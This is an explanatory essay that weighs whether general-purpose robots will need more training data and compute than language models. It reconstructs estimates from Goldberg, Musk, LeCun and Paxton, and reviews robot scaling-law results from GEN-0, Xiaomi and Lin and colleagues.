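# Will robots need more data and compute than language models? The arguments and the evidence so far

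## The claim and how robots are trained

A general-purpose robot is one that could do most of the physical work in a home or a factory. Today's industrial arms mostly repeat the one job engineers set them up to do. Nobody has built a general-purpose robot yet, and many roboticists blame a shortage of training data. Some people go further and expect that training such a robot, perhaps a humanoid, will take far more data and computing power than training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

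The best-known figure in this discussion comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of recordings. This comparison shows how little robot data there is, but forecasting how much robots will need takes a further assumption. Goldberg makes one in passing when he imagines a robot trained on a "ChatGPT-sized set of robot data", which implies that a robot needs about as much experience as a language model needs text. He does not assume that it needs more. He also accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots,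 but questions how soon.

Another number that people often quote comes from Elon Musk. On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, he said that the training needs of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, are "probably at least ultimately 10x what is needed for the car" (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). He added that a humanoid has perhaps 1,000 times as many uses as a car, but that training does not grow in proportion. He had just been talking about Tesla's computing cluster in Texas, and the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics reported the remark as one about training infrastructure. Musk was comparing a humanoid with a self-driving car, not with a language model. He gave no figure for the car's training, so we can't tell from his estimate whether Optimus would need more training than a language model.

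Neither statement quite amounts to the claim that robots need more than language models do. The belief that robotics is short of data is much more widespread. Two surveys of the field, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) and *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), repeat it, as do company founders. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Lichtenberg (2026) quoted Oana Jinga of the warehouse-robot maker Dexory as saying that the industry lacks the data to train physical AI properly. Dexory sells the data its robots collect, so Jinga has an interest in this diagnosis. Goldberg likewise has an interest in the engineering methods he recommends, which Ambi uses, though both could still be right.

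### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers split text into tokens, units such as a word or part of a word, and feed the model a stretch of them. The model predicts the next token. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that one passage yields many such exercises, because the model can start predicting from any position in it.

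This broad first stage is called pretraining. The narrower training that follows, for instance on answering questions helpfully, is post-training. Pretraining uses text that people wrote for their own reasons, and nobody has to label it because it already contains the right answers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models now use tens of trillions. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. Potter says robotics has no such stock to draw on.

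Two more terms come from this work. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. For data alone it often has the form

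error = E + A / D^α

where D is the amount of data, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate. The exponent α matters most here, because it sets the price of improvement. If α is 0.3, ten times the data halves the removable part of the error. If it is 0.1, the same tenfold increase takes away only about a fifth.

### How a robot policy learns from recordings

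For most of its history, robotics worked without large datasets. Engineers wrote down the geometry of the arm and the physics of contact, and a planner computed the motion. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes why many researchers have moved away from this approach. The equations work in controlled settings, but deriving good ones for a messy house takes a great deal of expert effort, whereas learned control tends to improve with more data and compute. The shift to learned control made data the scarce resource.

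The learned part is a policy, a model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Most large policies come from imitation learning, which trains them to reproduce recorded movements that accomplished a task. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version in mathematical form. Each pair in the dataset contains an observation o_t, which is what the sensors registered at moment t, and an action a_t, which is what the demonstrator made the robot do. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over all pairs, making the recorded actions as probable as possible. With the preceding text as the observation and the next token as the action, this is the objective of language-model pretraining. The training procedures are nearly the same, but the pairs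 come from different sources.

Goldberg's example is a person repeatedly folding a towel by remote control. *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, documents a similar project with T-shirts in unusual detail. A person moves two small 3D-printed arms, and two larger robot arms copy the motion. Thirty times a second, a computer stores three camera images, one from between the arms and one from each wrist. It also stores seven joint angles and a gripper position for each arm, 16 numbers in total.

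A single training example starts from one of those instants. The policy receives the three images, the 16 numbers and the words "fold the t-shirt", and it predicts the next 30 actions, which cover one second of movement and total 480 numbers. Training compares these with the 480 recorded numbers that the person's hands produced. If the person closed the right gripper on a sleeve but the policy predicted an open gripper, the error is large, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the predicted gripper is more closed in similar scenes. This description is slightly simplified, because the real model turns random numbers into a movement in stages. That lets it choose one grip when a sleeve offers two good ones, instead of aiming uselessly between them.

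Lazzati and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, on recordings held back from training. They use it only to judge how well a policy fits the data, and explicitly not as a stand-in for success at the task. This caution matters for any scaling law in robotics, because a policy with a low prediction error may still fail at the task if small mistakes compound until the arm is in a position that no demonstrator recorded.

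Hugging Face's team recorded 5,688 attempts, about 131 hours, on eight robot stations. Two models trained on all the recordings succeeded in 40 and 20 percent of their trials, and neither succeeded with a crumpled shirt. The team then filtered out poor recordings, assembled a smaller set of better ones and changed the training recipe, and reached 90 percent. It scored each version from video of 20 trials, so 90 percent means 18 successes, and the team's statistical method gives a range of roughly 72 to 98 percent.

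The 131 hours covered only the last stage of training, so multiplying them by the number of chores in a household would be misleading. The team began with π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a model already trained on images and text. Other people had already trained these two on many robots and tasks. Much of the dispute is about how much of a skill carries over from one task to the next. Learning a wide range of tasks seems to be what takes the most data, since a single skill can take even less than 131 hours. Cadene and colleagues cite a system that combined trial and error with human corrections and reached near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one to two hours of practice on the real robot.

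Robot developers use four main kinds of data. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records its sensors and movements. With a handheld gripper, a person does the task using a robot-style gripper fitted with a camera, so the recording captures the gripper's path without a robot. Egocentric video shows a task from the viewpoint of the person doing it, usually through a head-mounted camera, and contains no robot movements. In simulation, software computes how a virtual robot and virtual objects move, and supplies both the images and the motor data. An hour of data is more useful from some of these sources than from others, so the total number of recorded hours means little without knowing the kind of data.

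### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument that robots will need more than language models has five premises:

1. General physical skill needs at least as much experience as language ability needs text.
2. Skill improves only slowly as robot data grow.
3. People must collect robot data on purpose, at a cost that limits the amount.
4. Human video, simulation and language models cannot replace most of those data.
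5. The computing power that training needs grows with the data.

Goldberg's forecast depends on premise 1, but his editorial doesn't argue for it separately. Aude Billard, a roboticist at EPFL in Lausanne, came closer to doing so in a debate at the field's main conference in May 2025. She argued that robotics differs from language because physical tasks vary without limit, while real data are scarce and simulations still fall short. This is a reason to expect that robots will need a lot of data, but not an estimate of how much. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* recounts that, in the same debate, Russ Tedrake of MIT reported that robots had begun to recover from their own mistakes as his team's demonstrations covered more tasks, without anyone programming the recoveries. If this happens widely, premise 2 looks too pessimistic. But Tedrake was describing his own laboratory's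 results, and he too thought that solving robotics may take decades.

Premise 3 describes current practice fairly well. Lichtenberg reports Goldberg's complaint that eight hours of a demonstrator's tedious work yield only eight hours of data. The premise need not stay true, and Goldberg's own remedy depends on it changing. He wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, get robots into paid work early and save the data they record there.

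Premise 4 draws the most direct opposition. In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Ajoundani (2026) argues that abundant recordings of physical behaviour already exist in human motion, internet video and simulation, and that the central bottleneck includes the lack of tools to convert them into something a robot can learn from. Ajoundani concedes that most of this material is not directly usable yet, because it lacks action labels for any particular embodiment (a robot's own joints, hands and sensors). Ajoundani and Goldberg therefore disagree less about today's facts than about which problem will be solved first. Goldberg thinks that recovering precise finger and object motion from flat video will stay unsolved for the foreseeable future.

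### Three conclusions that can come apart

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to say what robots need more of. The claim may be that a general-purpose robot needs more data than a language model, measured in some unit. It may instead be that each gain in skill costs more money, or that training takes more computing operations. People switch between these claims, but it is easy to find cases where one is true and another is false.

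Tesla's cars show that a system can need a lot of data without the data being expensive to collect. Customers buy the cars and drive them anyway, and the recordings come as a by-product. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk agreed that a humanoid cannot easily copy this, because nobody will buy a robot that does not yet work. He planned to build 10,000 to 30,000 robots that would practise in what he called an "Optimus Academy", alongside millions of simulated ones. A humanoid might therefore need no more hours of data than a car and still cost far more to train, because the company must pay for every robot that collects the data. The contrast with language models is sharper, because their developers could start with text that already existed.

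Training on more data doesn't always take more compute. By the rule of thumb above, compute depends on the size of the model as much as on the number of tokens, and robot policies tend to be small, partly because they must respond while the arm is moving. The main parts of the T-shirt model have about 2.3 billion parameters. A policy of that size could train on fifty times as many tokens as a language model with 230 billion parameters and use half the compute. Compute can also be high relative to the amount of data. Hugging Face's team used more than 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on its 131 hours of recordings because it trained on them repeatedly in dozens of runs. Simulation goes further by using compute to avoid collecting data at all.

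Finally, the claim that robots need more data can be true or false of the same robot, depending on whether we count the data it takes in or the commands it puts out. Musk told Patel that a Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and puts out two kilobytes a second of control commands. Epoch AI puts the world's stock of good text at 300 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 million gigabytes at roughly four bytes a token. One car would take in that much video in a little over nine days, but it would have to drive for about 19,000 years to put out that much in commands.

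## How to compare robot experience with text

Premise 1 holds that general physical skill needs at least as much experience as language ability needs text. Testing it requires a common unit, because text comes in words and robot experience comes in hours of video and joint angles. Goldberg's editorial only implied the premise, but he went further in an interview from about the same time, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). He said that training robots is "much more complex, so we'll need much more data" than the 100,000 years of text behind language models. His example was picking up a glass, which takes precise perception and exact placement of the fingertips. That is a good reason to think manipulation is hard, but whether it takes more than 100,000 years of data depends on what those years measure.

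### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence but doesn't show the arithmetic, which is easy to reconstruct. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and a person reads perhaps 250 words a minute.

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute = 45 billion minutes ≈ 85,600 years

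This calculation assumes that the reader reads 24 hours a day. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 257,000 years. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has often quoted a figure of 170,000 years. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his calculation, which uses the same reading speed and an eight-hour day but a smaller corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

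Goldberg put the largest robot dataset at about one year, or 8,760 hours. That is close to the roughly 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence collected for its first large model, π0, according to the roboticist Chris Paxton in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* Goldberg's figure gives the gap of 100,000 to 1, but it counts only recordings that people made by teleoperation. He also reports that Ambi's package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data over four years of work. Including that data would shrink the gap to about 4,500 to 1, though sorting packages probably teaches a robot little about cooking. He estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, which would nearly close the gap, but he thinks video without robot movements isn't enough.

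Developers have since assembled much larger collections, including the DYNA-2 dataset of a million hours, or 114 years. If video of people counts as robot experience, Goldberg's gap falls to about 900 to 1, or 750 to 1 with the rebuilt figure of 85,600 years.

The text side of the comparison can vary just as much. A person would need about 1,700 years to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, only 15 times as long as a million hours of recordings. Newer models use far more text, partly because text is cheap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers have usually found it more economical to add new text than to get more out of each document. A training corpus may therefore be much larger than language ability requires.

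### From hours to tokens

Using reading time to compare text with robot experience assumes a conversion rate between the two. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 5.6 tokens a second, so comparing a year of robot recordings with a year of reading treats each second of robot experience as worth about 5.6 tokens of text. That rate is based only on human reading speed.

Paxton uses a different rate. He assumes that a robot records ten camera frames a second and that each frame is worth one token, because most of what a frame shows was already in the previous one. A million hours of recording is 3.6 billion seconds, which at this rate gives 36 billion tokens, about 1/400 of Llama 3.1's corpus.

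A model that trained on those frames would process far more tokens than that. If each frame is split into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and each patch becomes one token, ten frames a second produce 2,560 tokens, and the same million hours comes to about 9 trillion. A million hours from robots like Hugging Face's shirt folders, with three cameras at 30 frames a second, would come to 83 trillion tokens. That is about twice the 40 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the largest text corpus that *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists.

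Another method ignores the video and counts only the information in the behaviour. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human activities such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube produce around 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. If a token of text carries about 4 bits, as the LessWrong essay assumes, such behaviour carries as much information as about two and a half tokens a second.

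| How to count a second of robot experience | Tokens per second | Tokens in a million hours | 15 trillion tokens of text, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in human behaviour | 2.5 | 9 billion | 1,700 times as much |
| Reading time | 5.6 | 20 billion | 750 times as much |
| One useful token per frame, 10 frames a second | 10 | 36 billion | 420 times as much |
| 256 patches per frame, 10 frames a second | 2,560 | 9 trillion | 1.6 times as much |
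| 256 patches per frame, three cameras, 30 frames a second | 23,040 | 83 trillion | about a fifth as much |

The same recordings can thus look far too small or larger than any text corpus. The patch counts surely overstate how much information the recordings contain. In a tenth of a second the shirt moves slightly and the table and wall don't move at all, so nearly all the new tokens repeat old ones, though a model must still spend computing power on them. Text has much less of this repetition because writers leave most things out. Someone who writes that the cup is on the shelf, for example, doesn't mention the wallpaper. The podcaster Lex Fridman raised this objection with LeCun in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Lian He of Lightwheel, a Chinese supplier of robot data, made a similar point in a discussion about how many hours of data robots need, which the Chinese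 business outlet Huxiu reported in *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026). He said that people have condensed language over a very long time, and that nobody has refined pixels to the same degree.

The low counts may understate the value of robot data, though. A frame in which the gripper just misses the sleeve could be worth much more than one token, and Paxton acknowledges that his rate may be wrong. In the post that Le reproduces, LeCun even treats repetition as an advantage, arguing that a model that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy. Such a model could indeed predict nothing if no part of the data depended on any other.

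LeCun also gives a reason to doubt that any fixed exchange rate makes sense. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that cutting video into squares and predicting them as if they were words doesn't work very well, because so much of the detail is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, for example, no model can predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view. If LeCun is right, much of a model's training may go to video tokens that don't help it learn to handle objects. He now chairs a company that is developing an alternative method, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But words and frames do differ in this way, so a model needn't learn equal amounts from equal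 numbers of text and video tokens.

These conversions measure only existing data, so none of them can establish premise 1. Estimating how much data a robot needs also requires assuming a target.

### Paxton's thousand robots

Paxton's target is 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the training corpus for Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta. One robot recording 10 tokens a second without a break would need about 6,300 years to reach that. No robot does something new and useful every second of the day, so he multiplied by ten and rounded up to 70,000 robot-years. That allowance looks reasonable given what Lian told Huxiu: a skilled collector works eight to ten hours a day, and only a third to a half of the video is usable, so the usable video covers 11 to 21 percent of a full day.

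He then brought the total down in three steps, with a fleet of robots, simulation and human video:

70,000 robot-years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for human video = 0.7 years

Dividing by 1,000 exposes a weakness in Goldberg's forecast, which assumed that the world would keep collecting about one year of robot data per year. A thousand robots that each did something useful a tenth of the time would collect 100 years of data per year. But the division is valid only if the robots do different things in different places. Paxton himself stresses this, and he doubts that laboratories or factories offer enough variety.

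The two divisions by ten are harder to defend. Paxton describes the mix as ten years of simulation and another ten years of human video for each year of robot data. That makes 21 years in total, not 100, and with that mix the fleet would need 3.3 years. Dividing by ten twice would be justified only if each year of human video came with roughly ten years of simulation of its own.

Even the smaller saving assumes that a year of simulation or video is as useful for training as a year of robot recordings. Paxton based his ratios on experiments that trained robots on mixtures of data. One used 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 10 real ones per task, a ratio of 100 to 1, which he cut to 10 to 1 to be cautious. Such an experiment can show that simulated demonstrations help, but not that they replaced 990 real ones. To test that, researchers would have to measure how many real demonstrations produce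 the same result without simulation.

Paxton acknowledges that the savings may not "stack". If the hard part of robotics turns out to be the contact between a gripper and the things it touches, simulation and video might do little to reduce the amount of robot data needed. If they saved nothing, the same fleet would take 70 years. Matching Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens instead of Llama 2's 2 trillion would multiply every figure by 7.5, giving about 5 years with Paxton's savings, 25 years with the corrected mix and more than 500 years with no savings. His optimism is plausible in some of these cases, but we can't tell from the arithmetic which one applies.

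### What a child's experience suggests

Children become physically capable without anyone recording trillions of tokens, so their experience offers a different way to set a target. In the best-known version of this comparison, LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, and he assumes each carries 10 bytes a second.

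16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

His text corpus is 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child has taken in 57 times as much, which he rounded to 50. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* used this figure to explain why humanoids struggle, comparing a child's experience to an ocean and AI training sets to puddles.

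The waking hours are about right, but 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fibre is too high. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses 10 bits instead, based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, and only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. The essay also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth more information, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. With these corrections, a four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes, which is four times LeCun's corpus but about the same as the 80 terabytes that 40 trillion tokens would occupy.

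LeCun's own claim has changed in the same direction. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a more recent version, in which all the text on the internet is about 10^14 bytes and a four-year-old has seen roughly the same amount of data, so the child no longer has a fiftyfold advantage.

Even the corrected figure depends on where in the visual system you measure. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second reach the retina, 10^6 leave it, and 10^4 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. At 10^4 bits a second, four years of sight would take up 72 gigabytes, less than 1/250 of LeCun's text corpus.

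Blind children are another reason to doubt byte counts as a measure of experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who commented on the LessWrong essay, estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data that reach the brain. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on a missing sense. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports LeCun's answer, which is that blind children learn through touch. They surely do, but if Byrnes's estimate is roughly right, touch supplies only a tiny fraction of the bytes, so the volume of raw input can't be what makes a child capable.

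Measured in hours, a child's experience supports the opposite conclusion. Sixteen thousand hours is 1.8 years, not much more than the dataset behind π0. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 55,000 hours, or 6.3 years, and a million-hour dataset holds 18 times that. LeCun himself says that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher in one attempt. Children therefore acquire broad physical skills from a few years of experience, so the tasks themselves don't require 100,000 years.

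A count of human experience should include all waking hours, not just the hours of practice at one task, because people learn new tasks quickly by drawing on what they already know. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. Players took more than twenty minutes after the researchers made objects such as ladders and enemies unrecognisable.

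The existence of an efficient learner doesn't mean that robot developers have one. A 12-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, while Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 110,000 times as much text. If a robot policy needed 110,000 times a child's physical experience, that would be about 700,000 years, and premise 1 would easily be true. The same calculation with GPT-3's smaller corpus gives about 14,000 years. For driving, a physical task, Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenage driver, even if the teenager's whole life counts as training. Applying that range to the 12-year-old's physical experience gives 6,000 to 63,000 years.

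These figures are probably too high, because language models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 12-year-old does. The LessWrong essay also argues that self-driving systems need so much data partly because their models must fit on a car's small computer, and smaller models need more data to reach the same error. Patel doubts that size explains much, because he calculates from published scaling laws for text that even an infinitely large model would cut the data requirement only about tenfold. Either way, anyone who cites the child's 55,000 hours as a forecast for robots has to explain how a robot would learn as efficiently as a child.

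Evolution may partly explain that efficiency. If some of the learning happened during evolution, then childhood is only the last stage of training, and counting only its hours underestimates the total. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store the trained parameters of a large model, which take up terabytes. At two bits per base pair, the genome is only about 0.75 gigabytes. He suggests that evolution supplied the goals and settings of the learning process, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

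This is a strong argument that babies are not born with something like a pretrained model, but a weaker argument that evolution does little to reduce the experience they need. Foals walk within hours of birth, with a genome no larger than ours. According to the LessWrong essay, inborn drives such as curiosity and pain are also the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so developers would have to design or search for a substitute. Evolution has also had far more time to shape movement than language. Children are therefore less convincing evidence that a small amount of data is enough when the skill is physical.

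Children also choose what they learn from. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another to the floor and watch until they have learned that everything falls. A helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern grants that ideal exploration could in theory explain the whole gap between people and machines, since a learner that always picks the most informative example can improve exponentially faster. But he observes that real children don't explore like that, since they watch the same video hundreds of times and press buttons more or less at random.

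His objection seems stronger for watching than for handling things. A child who drops a spoon twenty times sees twenty slightly different falls, each linked to a movement the child made. Robots can practise this way too, and the system from the first section that mastered difficult tasks in one to two hours combined practice with human corrections. Recordings of other people's movements don't show a learner the results of its own choices. If children learn so much per hour because they act, robots might need fewer hours than the recorded datasets suggest, but those hours would need to include their own practice.

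### Million-hour targets

Companies disagree about how many hours they need, which is unsurprising given the many possible conversions. Huxiu reports that people in the industry talk of needing 100,000 hours, a million or even 100 million. Peng Pai, who co-founded a company that makes street-cleaning robots, told the outlet that no figure can yet be verified. He said many of them come from experience or from converting the token counts of language models, and nobody can refute them because the industry hasn't reached that scale.

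Such targets can vary widely with the choice of conversion above. Fifteen trillion tokens is 1.6 million hours at 2,560 tokens a second, but about 417 million hours at Paxton's 10 tokens a second.

Zheng Yujing, whose company sells tools for managing robot data, cautiously guessed that manipulation by vision-language-action models would need at least 100,000 to a million hours of data. That range is 11 to 114 years, and a requirement within it would make premise 1 false by Goldberg's measure, but Zheng was giving a minimum. Patel says that developers have already collected millions of hours of demonstrations without getting robots that can do complex, open-ended work. That doesn't refute a million-hour target, because he doesn't say how many of those hours went into any one model or what kind they were, and a defender of the target can always reply that they were the wrong kind. Targets also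 don't usually specify whether they mean recorded or usable hours, which by Lian's estimate differ by a factor of two or three.

They seldom specify the robot's job either. Lian said that customers' needs differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, depending on whether they want one task done or a model that can do anything. Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at the robotics company Spirit AI, argued that discussing quantities makes no sense before agreeing on how to judge the robot. People accept a language model's answer if it sounds reasonable, but an error of a few millimetres can ruin a robot's movement.

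Peng would rather measure what new data add to what a model has already learned. He said a street-cleaning robot may learn almost nothing from a hundred kilometres of empty road at midday, while one plastic bag outside a busy food market can reveal that its cameras and laser scanner give conflicting results about what counts as an obstacle. Guo's team looks at how much of a job its robots can do in a new place without new recordings, and how little data they need to learn a new skill. Guo said scaling up has little commercial value if each new factory still requires a large amount of fresh data, however big the pretraining set becomes.

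## How robot performance improves with more robot data

Premise 2 is that skill improves only slowly as robot data grow. If so, a company could collect millions of hours of recordings and still have an unreliable robot; otherwise, today's datasets may be closer to sufficient than Goldberg's comparison suggests. Several teams have measured how skill changes with more data, some on physical robots, and they mostly find diminishing returns, with each gain taking more data than the one before. How much more depends on what they add to the dataset and how they measure the result.

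### The cost of halving the error

Many of these measurements use a power law of the form

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1. This is the scaling law from the first section without the constant E, so it assumes that enough data could bring the error as close to zero as anyone likes. To halve the error, a developer must multiply the data by

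2^(1/α)

Halving the error takes about 10 times the data when α is 0.3, as in the first section, and about 1,000 times when α is 0.1. A company with 10,000 hours of recordings would need 100,000 hours in the first case, which several companies have already collected, and 10 million in the second. The difference grows for larger improvements. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 2,000 times the data when α is 0.3 and ten billion times when it is 0.1.

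### GEN-0

In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes one of the largest tests of how robot performance improves with more robot data. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces.

In its first experiment, the company varied model size and measured the error in predicted actions on a long task kept out of training. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. The company compares this to "ossification", the term language-model researchers use when a small model can no longer absorb new data. Those researchers had seen it in models of around 10 million parameters, and the company suggests that physical skill requires a much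 larger model. Three model sizes are weak evidence for this claim, and the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters. But the result matters for premise 2, because a flattening curve may only mean that the model is too small for its data.

In the second experiment, the company pretrained models on different portions of its recordings, then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training recordings in different places. More pretraining data reduced the prediction error on all 16 sets, and the improvement followed a power law. For clothes handling, the company extended the curve to predict the error after pretraining on a billion recorded movements.

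The company then tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models trained on only 5.6 hours of task recordings, 1 percent of those available, succeeded more often if they had more pretraining. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with all 550 or more hours of task data. Pretraining therefore replaced some of the task data, but not all of it.

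Generalist AI doesn't state the value of α in its write-up, so readers can't calculate how much data the next halving would take. It gives computing power only relative to its largest run, and it doesn't say how many robot trials the success rates are based on. It also uses these curves in discussions with business partners, which gives it a reason to present them favourably.

The company's curves suggest that data still limit performance, since the error was still falling as the dataset grew. One heading in the announcement reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but the company seems to mean that it can now collect recordings quickly.

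### Xiaomi's 20,000-hour test

The electronics company Xiaomi has published enough numbers to estimate a scaling exponent. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and egocentric cameras. The scaling test used only about 20,000 of those hours because the team had limited compute.

The team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the 20,000 hours. It then gave each version the same post-training on robot recordings and tested it in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. The four test tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. A version with no pretraining on actions succeeded 26 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 53 percent with 2,500 hours, 69 percent with 10,000 and 75 percent with 20,000.

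The corresponding failure rates after pretraining are 47, 31 and 25 percent. These fit a power law with α of about 0.30, so halving the failure rate would take ten times the data. If the trend continued, all 100,000 hours would bring failures down to about 15 percent, and a failure rate of 5 percent would take roughly 4 million hours. This is a rough projection from three points, and it assumes that more data could eventually eliminate failures altogether. Still, it shows that a robot can improve steadily and remain far from dependable. The team reports that performance "shows no sign of saturation" and that the gains are getting smaller, both of which a power law predicts.

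Model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did, and the team concluded that data were the main bottleneck. On the robot, the success rate rose from 61 percent with the smallest model to 75 and 79 percent with the two larger ones. The smallest model had 2.6 billion parameters, so these results are compatible with Generalist AI's finding that a 1-billion-parameter model was too small.

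Pretraining also appears to reduce the data needed for a new task. The team fine-tuned its finished model on 36 hours of recordings covering four tasks that weren't in its own robot data, such as loading laundry and refilling a printer. The model succeeded in 75 percent of trials. π0.5, one of the models Hugging Face used for its shirt folders, succeeded in 40 percent after fine-tuning on the same recordings. The two models differ in design as well as pretraining, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the extra data.

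### Why variety counts for more than volume

When a company adds hours to a dataset, it usually adds both new rooms and objects and more repetitions of the same movements. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of each separately in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a robot arm.

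Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a capped drink bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad. The researchers recorded each task in 32 places, with a different object in each and about 110 usable demonstrations per place. They trained policies on various subsets of this data and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers who didn't know which policy was running scored each step from 0 to 3, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

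Their raw scores allow a direct comparison between recording in more places and recording more in each place:

| Training data | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|
| About 450 demonstrations from 4 places | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| About 450 demonstrations from 32 places | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| About 3,600 demonstrations from 32 places | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places improved the scores more than collecting eight times as many demonstrations did. Beyond about 50 demonstrations per place, extra ones made little difference. In another experiment, with 16 places and 64 objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

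Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to the gap between each score and a perfect 1. When they increased the number of places and objects together, the exponent α was 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse task, so tripling both roughly halved the gap. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations when the places and objects stayed the same. Premise 2 therefore describes these tasks well if "more data" means more demonstrations with the same places and objects, but not if it means more varied ones.

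To check the result, the researchers recorded two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in 32 places with 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected the demonstrations in one afternoon. In new places, the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5 percent of trials at folding a towel and 90 percent at unplugging a charger.

This is probably because a policy can use anything that stays constant in its training data. If every demonstration comes from one kitchen, the counter's colour or a lamp's position may help the policy predict the next movement. A recording from a different kitchen makes these misleading clues useless, whereas another from the same kitchen repeats them.

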